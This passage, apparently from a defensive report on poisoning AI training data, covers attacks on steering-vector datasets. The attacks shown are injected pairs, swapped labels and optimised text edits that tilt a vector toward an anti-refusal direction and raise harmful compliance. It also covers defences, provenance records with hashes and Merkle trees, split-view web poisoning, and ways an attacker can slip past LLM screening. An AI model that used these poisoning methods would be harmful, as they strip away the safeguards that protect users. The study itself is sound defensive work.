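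$$\theta = \arctan\frac{pk}{1-p}.$$

If the injected difference vectors are as long as the clean ones, 10% corruption turns the steering vector by about 6 degrees and 30% turns it by about 23. If they are three times as long, 10% corruption turns it by about 18 degrees. An attacker would therefore prefer texts that produce large differences, but unusually large differences are also the easiest to filter out.

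Injected pairs with swapped labels point in the opposite direction from clean pairs, so each one cancels a clean pair and shortens the steering vector without turning it. Pairs of meaningless text also shorten the vector, because they have no consistent direction and contribute almost nothing to the average.

| Injected pairs | Turn at 10% | Intended part left at 10% | Turn at 30% | Intended part left at 30% |
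|---|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles, equal length | 6° | 0.9 | 23° | 0.7 |
| At right angles, three times the length | 18° | 0.9 | 52° | 0.7 |
| Labels swapped | 0° | 0.8 | 0° | 0.4 |
| Meaningless text | 0° | 0.9 | 0° | 0.7 |

A developer can compensate for a short vector by raising $\alpha$, the steering strength. This doesn't correct a vector that has turned, because a higher $\alpha$ also amplifies the unwanted part. In the first row of the table, restoring the eastward part from 0.7 to 1 would raise the northward part from 0.3 to 0.43.

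### Replacing whole pairs

Anderson and colleagues measured these effects in three models with 3 billion to 7 billion parameters, using six behaviours that included power-seeking, survival instinct and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. For each behaviour, they corrupted up to 40% of the 800 training pairs, then tested the resulting steering vector on 200 multiple-choice questions. They scored how strongly the model favoured the answer with the trait over the answer without it, averaged over three runs.

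Steering mostly still worked when 10% to 20% of the 800 pairs (80 to 160) were corrupted. Strings of random characters had little effect even above 20%. Swapped labels weakened most behaviours considerably once they affected more than 20% of the pairs. Coordinated pairs, which came from a dataset for a different behaviour, did the most damage.

When the researchers repeated some of these tests with 8,068 training pairs, the same percentages had about the same effects. At that size, 20% is roughly 1,600 pairs. So the share of injected pairs mattered more than their number, as we would expect of an average.

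The vectors changed much as they do in the simple example. Random text and swapped labels both shortened the vectors but barely changed their direction, and swapped labels shortened them much more. Only coordinated pairs consistently changed the direction. Anderson and colleagues tuned the steering strength on the clean vector and then kept it fixed, so a developer who retuned it would probably see a smaller drop in performance from random text or swapped labels than the reported scores suggest.

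The effect of coordinated pairs depends on how the two behaviours are related. Anderson and colleagues measured this by the cosine similarity between the behaviours' vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for incorrigibility (resisting attempts to change one's goals) had a similarity of −0.67. When the researchers injected incorrigibility pairs into the coordination dataset, coordination weakened and the incorrigibility score rose in the 3-billion-parameter model. The incorrigibility score didn't rise in the two larger models, though such differences between models were uncommon.

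Some of that rise may occur only because the injected pairs weaken the vector's push away from incorrigibility. The clean coordination vector has a component of −0.67 in the incorrigibility direction. If 30% of the pairs are injected and all differences have equal length, the component becomes $0.7 \times (-0.67) + 0.3$, or about −0.17. The injected share would have to pass about 40% before the vector pushed the model toward incorrigibility.

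Coordination and power-seeking had a similarity of 0.80. Injecting one related behaviour into another had a smaller effect and sometimes improved steering towards the intended trait, but it still strengthened the injected one. A developer who tested only the intended trait could easily miss the injection. A general benchmark wouldn't help much, since corrupted vectors barely changed the models' scores on a 100-question test of general knowledge.

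### Replacing the ordinary mean

Since the vector depends on two means, Anderson and colleagues tried replacing the ordinary mean with one less sensitive to outliers. The most reliable replacement was an estimator that Lee and Valiant published in 2022. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, the method uses the ordinary mean to find the central region of the data, then takes a new average that gives points outside that region less weight the further away they are.

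Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, spell out a version with a firmer cut-off:

1. Make a provisional estimate of the mean from half of the points. This involves splitting them into ten groups, averaging each group, and taking the median of the ten averages in every dimension.
2. Measure how far each point lies from the provisional mean, and discard the furthest ones. The developer has to choose how many, based on a guess about how much of the data is bad.
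3. Use the remaining points from the other half to correct the provisional mean.

For a steering dataset, the developer applies the method separately to the activations with the trait and those without it, then subtracts one result from the other. Applying the method to the differences within pairs usually worked less well.

When up to 30% of the dataset was random text, the method's vectors steered as well as vectors from the clean pairs alone. When fewer than 40% of the labels were swapped, the method also repaired most of the damage, mainly by restoring the vector's length. It removed most of the effect of coordinated pairs when the two behaviours were opposed, and it changed clean datasets very little.

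The robust method was much less dependable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. It relies on injected points lying further from the centre than genuine ones, but the activations for two similar behaviours overlap. In one case, Anderson and colleagues injected power-seeking pairs into a wealth-seeking dataset. The robust vector ended up closer to the power-seeking vector than the ordinary mean did, because the method had treated genuine pairs as outliers.

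Distance is a weak signal even without this overlap, because activations have thousands of dimensions. Anderson and Phillips explain the problem using idealised data that varies by about one unit in each of $d$ dimensions. A typical point then lies $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean, which is 64 units when $d$ is 4,096. A tight cluster of injected points could sit at the same distance, so no single one would stand out. If they made up 10% of the data, they would still move the mean by about 6.4 units, compared with an ordinary sampling error of about $\sqrt{4096/800}$, or 2.3 units, for 800 clean points.

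Some other estimators look for a direction in which the whole dataset varies too much, which should expose such a cluster. But one of them, quantum entropy scoring, often found no outliers in the corrupted steering data. Anderson and colleagues think this is because activations don't follow the bell-shaped distribution the method assumes, and probably also because there are more dimensions than samples.

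The robust methods still fell short with 8,068 pairs, but this is weak evidence for the claim that small datasets can't be the whole explanation. That many pairs is only about twice the dimension, $d = 4{,}096$. In theory, many of these methods need on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. For an error of 0.1, that is about 410,000 samples, ignoring constants.

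### Small edits across many texts

An attacker who controls the whole dataset can corrupt it by editing the texts, without replacing any pairs. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) started with datasets of 20 pairs for harmless traits, such as answering in Spanish or writing only in lower case. They made small, optimised edits so that the resulting vector would also weaken the model's refusals.

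The edits exploit a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from the model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. A steering vector with a component in the opposite direction, which Aidakhmetov and colleagues call the anti-refusal direction, therefore makes refusals less likely whenever the developer uses it.

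The researchers edited about 120 tokens in each dataset of 40 texts, roughly 6% of those they allowed themselves to change. They didn't edit the instruction that defined the trait, so the dataset still appeared to be about Spanish or lower case, and most of the edited texts read as plausible paraphrases. Each edit slightly shifts the activation for one text. Random shifts would mostly cancel in the average, but the researchers chose edits whose shifts added up.

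The experiments covered four traits in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and each of the eight attacks was repeated three times. The clean vectors were almost at right angles to the anti-refusal direction, with cosine similarities between −0.10 and 0.10. After the edits, the average similarity was between 0.22 and 0.59.

The advertised trait can survive a tilt of this size because the tilted vector still has a large component at right angles to the anti-refusal direction. In the most successful attack, the vector's similarity to that direction was 0.48. A vector of length 1 with that similarity has a component of 0.48 along the direction and one of $\sqrt{1-0.48^2}$, or 0.88, at right angles to it. Nearly all of the clean vector lay in that second part. In seven of the eight cases, the poisoned vectors were also about as long as the clean ones, so a check on length would have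 found little.

With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of 100 harmful requests, none of which contained a trigger or a jailbreak. With clean vectors at the same strength, they complied with less than 11% in seven of the eight cases. The largest increase was from 4% to 55%, for the lower-case vector in Llama. On harmless prompts, the advertised trait appeared about as often as before the poisoning, and the largest change was an increase of 11 percentage points.

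Lower case in Gemma was the exception. Even the clean vector produced lower-case text only 14% of the time, so a user who tried it would have noticed that it didn't work. The clean vector also led the model to comply with 25% of harmful requests.

Several conditions favoured the attackers. They had full access to the model, they knew which layer the user would steer, and they recommended the steering strength for the vector. They didn't test whether the edited texts would produce a harmful vector in a different model, or in any model with more than 8 billion parameters.

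### Why 6% was enough in one experiment and 10% too little in the other

Anderson and colleagues' percentage is a share of pairs, while the 6% in the other experiment is a share of tokens. The researchers in that other experiment limited the number of edits per text, so at least 24 of the 40 texts must have changed, which is a poison rate of at least 60% when measured in texts.

The size of the tilt is also consistent with the simple example. If an attacker injected whole pairs that pointed in the anti-refusal direction, with the same length as the clean ones, they would need to inject about 35% of the dataset to reach a similarity of 0.48, well above the 10–20% that steering tolerated.

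The two teams also measured different things. Anderson and colleagues tested the intended trait, the injected trait and general knowledge, but not whether the model still refused harmful requests. Their 10–20% is therefore not a safe limit for refusals, because a model could refuse fewer harmful requests while the intended trait hardly changed.

A contributor's influence depends on how much of the dataset they control. If they supply only 2 of the 20 pairs, edits of the same strength would move the average a tenth as far. Someone who writes the whole dataset can edit every pair, and a larger dataset offers little protection against them. At the same rate of editing, 800 pairs would need about 4,800 edits instead of 120, but a program makes the edits, so the extra ones take little effort.

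### Screening the texts and removing the refusal direction

Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag texts that looked harmful or tampered with. It flagged all 128 harmful requests in a control set and none of the 320 clean steering texts, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned ones (1.8%). Since the clean texts produced no false alarms, a cautious developer could reject a whole dataset after a single flag. But the 17 flags could cover at most 17 of the 24 poisoned datasets, so this rule would have missed at least seven. An attacker could also run the same check and redo any texts it flagged.

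Inspecting the vector was far more effective. If $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, a defender can subtract the part of the vector $v$ that lies along it:

$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - (v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

The resulting vector is at right angles to the refusal direction. On average, the defence removed 82% of the increase in harmful compliance caused by the poisoning. The advertised trait changed by at most 9 percentage points, and clean vectors were barely affected. However, the test favoured the defence, because the researchers removed the same direction they had targeted in the attack.

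Another experiment tested an attacker who adapts to a different defence, which rejects any vector whose similarity to the anti-refusal direction exceeds a limit. The attacker optimises the edits while keeping the similarity under that limit. With a limit of 0.10, the model complied with 5.7% of harmful requests, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector and 55% for the unrestricted attack. With a limit of 0.30, it complied with 8.3%.

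The test covered only lower case in Llama, and a limit that is safe there might not be safe elsewhere. Even with the limit at 0.30, the attacker reached a similarity of only 0.21. All eight original attacks raised harmful compliance by at least 19 percentage points, including the one with the smallest tilt, which had an average similarity of 0.22. A developer would do better to set the limit close to the range of clean vectors for the same model.

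Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects the defender to remove the refusal direction and who might therefore target a different one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, in every model tested, regions of up to five dimensions where all directions control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for unclear requests, and finds that other components of refusal remain after ablation.

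### Harmful vectors from clean data

Steering vectors computed from unpoisoned data can weaken refusals too. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) computed such vectors for traits including sycophancy and self-awareness. Steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. Steering towards some other traits made models safer.

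In five of six models, the similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect on jailbreak success. It explained almost none in the smallest model, which had 3 billion parameters. A vector that overlaps with the anti-refusal direction is therefore suspicious, but the overlap doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data.

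In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) then tested how well removing the refusal direction repairs such vectors. They compared this with their own method, which searches for a direction whose removal restores refusals without weakening the intended trait or making the model refuse harmless requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over several kinds of jailbreak.

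| Model | No steering | Ordinary vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid only 13% of the increase in Qwen2.5-7B, 15% in Llama and 45% in Qwen2.5-14B, far less than the 82% for poisoned vectors. This is probably partly because the attack had concentrated its harmful component in that one direction, while the harmful part of an ordinary vector can lie partly in other directions. Jailbreak prompts are also a harder test than plain requests. The learned direction did much better, but Li and Kasneci tested it on vectors from clean data, so its effectiveness against a deliberate attack is unknown.

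### Where people share steering data and vectors

People already exchange steering material. According to Aidakhmetov and colleagues, the Hugging Face Hub hosts vectors for popular open models, including Llama 3 and Mistral Large. Users of llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, can apply a downloaded vector with a single command-line option. Two Python libraries, repeng and steering-vectors, let users compute, share and apply vectors, and the company Goodfire sells access to a related form of steering. This exchange is still small compared with the sharing of whole models.

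*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited eight libraries and formats for sharing vectors, including these two and llama.cpp. None had digital signatures or checked files against a hash, so users can't rely on the software to detect a replaced vector. Four of the eight could run code from a file while loading it, which is how the malicious dataset got into Hugging Face's systems. The paper attributes this to pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data, although its own table lists other formats for one of the four, EasySteer.

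When the contributor publishes the texts along with the vector, a user can recompute the vector and compare it with the published one. A match rules out a substituted vector, but it shows only that the contributor did the calculation correctly. In the attack by Aidakhmetov and colleagues, the harmful edits are in the texts, so the recomputed vector would match exactly and still weaken refusals. Trying the vector on ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it does produce the advertised trait.

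A small set of harmful requests would be a better test. If a vector makes the model comply with 20% of such requests, the lowest rate among the eight attacks, a set of 20 has about a 99% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The developer should also run the same requests without the vector for comparison. A clear difference wouldn't show whether the vector came from an attack or just happens to overlap with refusal, but in either case the developer shouldn't deploy it unchanged.

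## What can records of a sample's origin detect, and what can they miss?

Testing a steering vector or a fine-tuned model can show that something is wrong with it, but a developer needs provenance records to find out how the harmful text got into the dataset. Records made early and checked before training can reveal a file that changed after approval, a web page that changed after a dataset listed it, and a sample that nobody authorised. They are much weaker against a stolen account or an approved contributor who submits harmful work, because every entry can then look valid.

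### A record for one preference pair

Suppose the made-up vendor from the first section asks a contributor to compare two answers to a question about vaccines. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the prompt | A chatbot user who agreed to share it, 3 March |
| Source of the answers | One model, with its exact version, instructions and settings |
| Task | Assignment 77,310, which the vendor gave to account C-0917 on 9 March |
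| Contributor | Account C-0917, which chose answer A at 14:02 that day |
| Reviewer | Account R-031, which approved the label on 10 March |
| Changes | On 11 March, version 2.4 of a script removed a phone number from the prompt; hashes before and after |
| Content hash | Hash of the final prompt, both answers and the label |

The content hash has to cover the label as well as the prompt and the answers, or an intruder could swap the label without changing the hash. The vendor also needs to store every pair in one fixed format, since even an extra space would change the hash.

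If the vendor fills in all these fields itself, a dishonest vendor or an intruder in its systems could invent any of them. The record is harder to forge if the contributor, the reviewer and the script each sign their own entry.

### Hashes, signatures, trees and logs

An intruder who can edit a file can often replace the hash stored next to it. A digital signature makes this replacement detectable. The signer computes the signature from the hash and a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check it with the signer's public key. The intruder can recompute the hash but can't produce a matching signature without the private key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed that hash, but not that they read the samples.

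The vendor could sign each of its 100,000 pairs, but separate signatures wouldn't reveal that a pair was missing. A Merkle tree combines all the hashes into one, which the vendor signs. For four pairs $s_1$ to $s_4$, it works as follows:

1. Hash each pair, including its label, to get $h_1$ to $h_4$.
2. Join $h_1$ and $h_2$ end to end and hash the result to get $h_{12}$. Do the same with $h_3$ and $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$.
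3. Join $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$ and hash the result to get the root, $R$. Sign $R$.

In symbols, with $\|$ for joining end to end,

$$h_i = H(s_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}).$$

The next table shows what happens when someone swaps the label of pair 3. The four-character hashes are invented. SHA-256, the usual method, produces hashes of 64 characters.

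| Hash | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 7a3f | 7a3f |
| $h_2$ | c0d2 | c0d2 |
| $h_3$ | 51be | **e894** |
| $h_4$ | 2f76 | 2f76 |
| $h_{12}$ | b16a | b16a |
| $h_{34}$ | 88c5 | **0d3b** |
| $R$ | 4e97 | **a2f1** |

The signature on 4e97 doesn't match a2f1, so the developer knows something has changed. Following the changed hashes down from the root leads to pair 3.

A tree also lets someone check a single pair without the others. To check pair 3, they need the pair, $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and the signed root. They recompute $h_3$, $h_{34}$ and $R$, then compare $R$ with the signed root. This is called an inclusion proof, and for 100,000 pairs it takes 17 extra hashes, because each level of the tree halves the number of branches. A developer who has the whole dataset doesn't need an inclusion proof and can compare two lists of hashes.

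*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) proposes this design for a model that recognises vehicles by sound. The training program recomputes the root and stops if it doesn't match. In the paper's experiments, relabelling 48 recordings of trucks as cars led the model to mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. These figures call for caution because, at the highest poison rate, the paper reports relabelling 192 trucks from a training set that had only about 182. The tree would detect even one swapped label, whatever its effect on the model.

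A signed root doesn't prove when the vendor made it, but an append-only log can establish the order of events. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) combines a chain like this with a Merkle tree of the dataset, and *MutMem-V2* (2026) uses a Merkle tree for the stored memories of AI agents. The log's operator could still rebuild the whole chain, or show different versions to different customers, unless outsiders keep copies of the latest hash and compare them. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on this kind of checking.

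### Five cases

Records of origin most easily detect changes made to a file after approval. In the earlier example, an intruder swapped one label from each of 100 honest contributors. If the vendor signed the root as soon as the reviewers finished, the delivered file wouldn't match it, and comparing the hashes would identify all 100 altered pairs. The check fails if the vendor computes the root only at delivery, or if the intruder controls the system that signs, as in October 2026, when LiteLLM's own release system signed the malware. Dahme counts a compromised annotation vendor among the possible attackers and rates signed files as effective against swapped labels. But the proposed tree is built after labelling, so a vendor that mislabelled the recordings beforehand would pass the check.

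If a web source changes after it is listed in a dataset, detecting the change requires a hash of its content from when the dataset's maintainer collected it. A hash of the list won't detect the change, because the links stay the same.

If an intruder adds an unauthorised sample before the vendor computes the root, the tree will include it. An inclusion proof would then show that the sample belongs to the signed dataset, but not that anyone asked for it. To find it, the vendor has to compare the dataset with its records of task assignments and submissions. A pair with no assignment is suspicious, and so is a total of 100,001 pairs when the vendor paid for 100,000. A public dataset that accepts samples from anyone may have no list of authorised samples to compare with.

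Someone who steals a contributor's account and key can submit samples with everything the record requires: a real account, a real assignment, and a valid signature. An unusual time or device might still raise suspicion. But if the owner has rented out the account from the beginning, as some Outlier workers offered to do, even those details will look normal, because the record has never described the owner's own work. Once a theft is discovered, the developer can use the record to find every sample submitted from the account since the theft.

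When an approved contributor submits harmful samples, the record of their origin can be completely accurate. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests an attacker who submits harmful samples directly to a crowdsourced dataset. The dataset contains 100 of these samples among 5,040 ordinary maths samples. A provenance check would have no basis for rejecting the 100. The record becomes useful after an inspector or a test finds a problem, because it identifies the contributor and lets the developer group that person's other samples.

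### Web pages that change after a dataset lists them

Some dataset maintainers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Users then download the content themselves, possibly years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve new content at the old addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content.

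"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examines ten image datasets, most of them with captions. By buying expired domains that had hosted images in LAION-400M, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, about 40,000 images, for $60. In a simulated attack, replacing 1,000 of its images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, even though the attacker couldn't edit the captions. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

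Their defence is to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image with its address. The downloading program hashes each image it receives and discards any that don't match. At the time, only two of the datasets, both collections of faces, had such hashes. Few users benefited from them, because only one of the six popular download programs the researchers examined for each dataset could check the hashes. LAION had published hashes with one version of its data, but they covered the text of the address and caption, not the image. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added image hashes, and the most popular download program added an option to check them. Three datasets published after the paper first appeared still had none.

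The check also rejects a lot of harmless content. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would discard 62% of the surviving images, most of which had presumably just been resized or recompressed. A perceptual hash, which stays about the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them. But attackers can design an image to match a perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a real defence.

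Early records also let the researchers look for past attacks. For CC3M, they had the original images and could search for domains that had changed both owner and content. They found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who served advertisements. For LAION-400M, they had only numerical summaries of the original images, so they couldn't make the same exact comparison. About 183 million images, or 45%, had changed according to those summaries. The researchers checked a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious.

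Text pages change too, and even a new date or advertisement makes the hash check fail. But fine-tuning and steering datasets are small, so a publisher can usually store and sign the text itself. If copyright or privacy prevents this, the hash check is the next best option.

A hash doesn't help if the content is already bad when the maintainer collects it. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia's regular snapshots would copy an article and vandalise it just before. Editors would soon undo the damage, but the snapshot would keep it, and its hash would be correct. The researchers suggest holding each snapshot back and applying later corrections from trusted editors. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

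### Comparing a dataset with an earlier version

Comparing a dataset with a signed earlier version makes small edits easy to find. In the steering attack that edited texts throughout a dataset, a language model used to screen the data missed nearly all of the poisoned texts, but comparing them with a signed clean version would have marked every edit. A reviewer might not recognise the edits as harmful, but could ask why someone had paraphrased more than half of a finished dataset, and reject the new version if there was no good answer.

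The comparison is less useful when a publisher changes every sample at once, for example by converting them to a new format. If a script made the changes, the developer can run it on the old version and look for samples that differ from the new version, since those have changed in some other way.

None of these checks work if the attacker wrote the first version, as in the steering experiment. A user who downloads such a dataset has no clean version to compare it with, and the attacker's signature on it would be valid. Comparing it with a later version would show only that the harmful edits were still there. The user has the best chance of detecting the edits if the attacker started from a public dataset and somebody finds the original.

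Old versions also remain in use after a publisher corrects a dataset. LAION (2024) reissued LAION-5B, its largest collection, after using lists of link and image hashes to help find and remove links to suspected child sexual abuse material. The new release doesn't change copies people already have. Matching against a list finds only content someone has already identified, so it couldn't have caught a new injected sample.

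### What the documentation and signing formats record

Most existing formats describe a dataset as a whole. Datasheets and data cards are documents about what a dataset contains and how its makers collected it. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, puts similar information into a form that programs can read. A bill of materials lists a product's components, and the software standards SPDX and CycloneDX can now list datasets and models as well. Content credentials instead attach signed information about origin and edits to an individual media file.

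| Format | What it records about the dataset | What it records about each sample |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or data card | Contents, collection process, intended uses, licence | Nothing |
| Croissant | Structure, description, licence; since version 1.1, lineage and rules for use | Which fields a sample has; its author only if the publisher includes such a field |
| Bill of materials | Which datasets and models went into a product, and their licences | Usually nothing |
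| Signed file | Who signed it, and whether it has changed since | Nothing, unless the signed hash is the root of a tree |
| Content credentials | Nothing | Creator, tools and edits, mainly for images and other media |
| Record like the one for the vaccine pair | Totals by contributor, source or date | Contributor, time, source, reviewer, changes and hash |

A record that describes a whole dataset can miss an injected sample, which may be one of 100,000. A datasheet might correctly state that paid contractors labelled the pairs and the vendor reviewed them, and that would still be true if an intruder had swapped 100 of the labels. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) makes the same criticism of data cards and proposes storing each image's history inside the image itself. Even content credentials help establish where content came from but not whether it is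 true, as NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025) acknowledges.

Version 1.1 of Croissant adds provenance records that programs can follow through a dataset's whole lineage, according to MLCommons (2026). An extension for responsible AI also covers labelling processes, according to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation. But *SetGo* (2026) points out that Croissant doesn't tell publishers what information is missing. It also notes gaps in two tools that developers use to track their work. MLflow records a model's settings and files but not the lineage of its data, while DataLad keeps versions of data and code but doesn't check whether the documentation is complete.

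Signing is more developed for models than for data. *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) describes a prototype that hashes a fine-tuned model, signs the hash with the free tool Sigstore, and writes the model's version and a dataset identifier to an append-only log. The system that runs the model refuses to load it if the hash, signature or log entry is wrong. This prevents someone from replacing the finished model, but a model trained on injected samples would pass. Ahi and colleagues suggest also logging the dataset's hash before training, so that nobody can later present a cleaner dataset as the one they used. Showing that the training run used the logged dataset requires a different kind of proof.

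### How complete are the records in practice?

Hugging Face and Kaggle generate Croissant files automatically, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS recommended the format for dataset papers in 2024. But an automatically generated file can contain only what the site already has. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) collected the metadata of 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face. All of them had creation and last-modified dates, which the site records automatically. Uploaders had specified the task for only 12.9% of the datasets and the language for 10.2%. If so few uploaders fill in the language, we can't expect many to record who wrote each sample.

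Records linking models to their training datasets are also patchy. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined about 152,000 models on Hugging Face, nearly all of which had at least one "like". They could link only 26% of the models to any training dataset, even when they counted datasets declared for the earlier models these were built on. They couldn't identify the dataset for 19% of the 12,514 dataset names listed on the models' pages.

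Information also gets lost between dataset and model. Many open licences require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 27.59% of models trained on datasets with both the licence text and a copyright notice had kept the notice. Licences aren't provenance records, but a copyright notice is short and may be legally required. Detailed records of each sample usually have no such protection, so they are probably lost more often.

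Some publishers don't provide hashes for their dataset files. In the Hugging Face discussion *Please provide a list of file hashes*, markusheimerl asked the publishers of Dolma, a large pretraining dataset, for a way to check a finished download. The user had resorted to comparing file names, which can show that a file is missing but not that its contents have changed.

Claims about record-keeping can be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects a statement in its earlier drafts that every experiment had recorded the exact version of the code. Only 6,084 of 27,877 records (21.8%) contained a version hash. All 6,084 were also marked as having unsaved code changes, so none of the hashes was enough to recover the code that had run. A customer who relies on a vendor's provenance records should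 therefore count how many samples have each field and test whether some of the entries can be traced to the source they name.

Reconstructing missing records is slow and uncertain. *OpenDataArena* (2025) traces which post-training datasets came from which others. This information is scattered across papers, Hugging Face pages and blog posts, so the project uses AI agents to collect it and match informal names to actual datasets. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) warns that models used for this purpose may invent connections. The reconstructed records also describe only whole datasets and can't identify a contributor whose name nobody recorded.

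### What merging, deduplication and rewriting remove

Developers rarely train on a dataset unchanged. Merging several datasets produces a new file that none of the suppliers' signatures match. But if the developer saves each supplier's signed root and the 17 hashes for each sample (about half a kilobyte per sample), anyone can still verify that a sample came from that supplier. This works after merging, shuffling and filtering, as long as the sample itself is unchanged. Many pipelines keep only a column with the source's name. Without that column, an auditor couldn't tell which of Olmo 3's SFT prompts came from OpenAssistant.

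If two accounts submit the same sample and deduplication keeps one copy, that copy's record may list only one of the accounts. If the sample turns out to be harmful, the developer would investigate that account and miss the other. The record should list both.

Rewriting causes the most trouble because the new text's hash no longer matches the original's. The agencies advise storing every lasting change as a new entry that documents what changed. When a model rewrites a sample, that entry also needs the original's hash. Without it, the record would show the model as the author and omit the person whose text it rewrote. A developer who found a harmful original would also need these hashes to find every sample a model had generated from it.

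Recovering even one missing detail about a sample's origin can take considerable work. *Refinement Provenance Inference* (2026) studies whether someone can tell from a fine-tuned model which of its training prompts another model had rewritten. A yes-or-no entry for each prompt, made at the time of rewriting, would have recorded this. Without that record, training a detector requires first fine-tuning additional models on separate mixtures of original and rewritten prompts.

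### Privacy costs

A record that can identify a hostile contributor also identifies the honest ones and shows when they worked and what they wrote. Publishing it could expose contractors, or users who discussed private matters with a chatbot. *MutMem-V2* keeps its detailed receipts out of its public release because they may contain identities and storage details. Another system, *ZKPROV* (2025), can prove that every required authority approved a dataset without revealing the authorities' identities.

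Replacing private information with its hash isn't enough to hide it. Someone with a list of contributors' email addresses could hash each one and look for a match. A preference label is easier still to recover, because it has only two possible values. If the prompt and answers are public, anyone can hash them with each label and see which hash is in the log. The usual solution is to add a long, secret random number before hashing. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* does this when it commits to a model's parameters.

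The secret number also helps when a contributor asks the developer to delete their data. An append-only log can't drop an entry, and the agencies that recommend one acknowledge that organisations may need to delete old material. If the log contains only hashes made with secret numbers, the developer can delete the text, the contributor's identity and the number, leaving a hash that reveals nothing useful. But an investigator who later suspects that the sample was injected can no longer trace it.

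## Can inspecting the samples find a few injected ones?

Provenance records can't show that an approved contributor's sample is harmful, so a developer also has to inspect the samples themselves. In the made-up delivery of 100,000 preference pairs, 100 are injected. A team that reviews a random 10% of the pairs will almost certainly see at least one of them:

$$1-(1-0.1)^{100} \approx 99.997\%.$$

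Reviewers also have to recognise an injected pair when they read it, which is hard when a bad label could be an honest opinion. If they read a tenth of the delivery and recognise only 2% of the injected pairs they read, each injected pair has a 0.2% chance of being caught. The chance of catching any of the 100 is then $1-0.998^{100}$, or about 18%. Reading every pair would raise it to 87% but take ten times as much reading. Reviewers who still read only a tenth would also reach 87% if they recognised 20% of the injected pairs they read.

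A program can check every pair, but it also flags clean ones. Suppose a detector flags 90% of injected pairs (its recall) and 1% of clean pairs (its false-positive rate). It flags 90 injected pairs and 999 clean ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct. If the same reviewers checked the flags by hand, they would confirm about two injected pairs. The developer would do better to discard all 1,089 flagged pairs, which removes 1% of the clean data and leaves 10 injected pairs in the dataset.

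The detector is much more useful if the developer can guess the target. In one version of the example, all the injected pairs were among the 2,000 about dangerous requests. Within that topic, the detector would flag 90 injected pairs and 19 clean ones, so 83% of its flags would be correct. Flags can also be more informative when the developer groups them by account.

### Filters and judges that read the text

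The simplest filter looks for repetition. It can catch an attacker who reuses a template, but not one who writes each sample differently or only changes labels.

Perplexity filters look for text that a language model predicts poorly. For a text of $T$ tokens,

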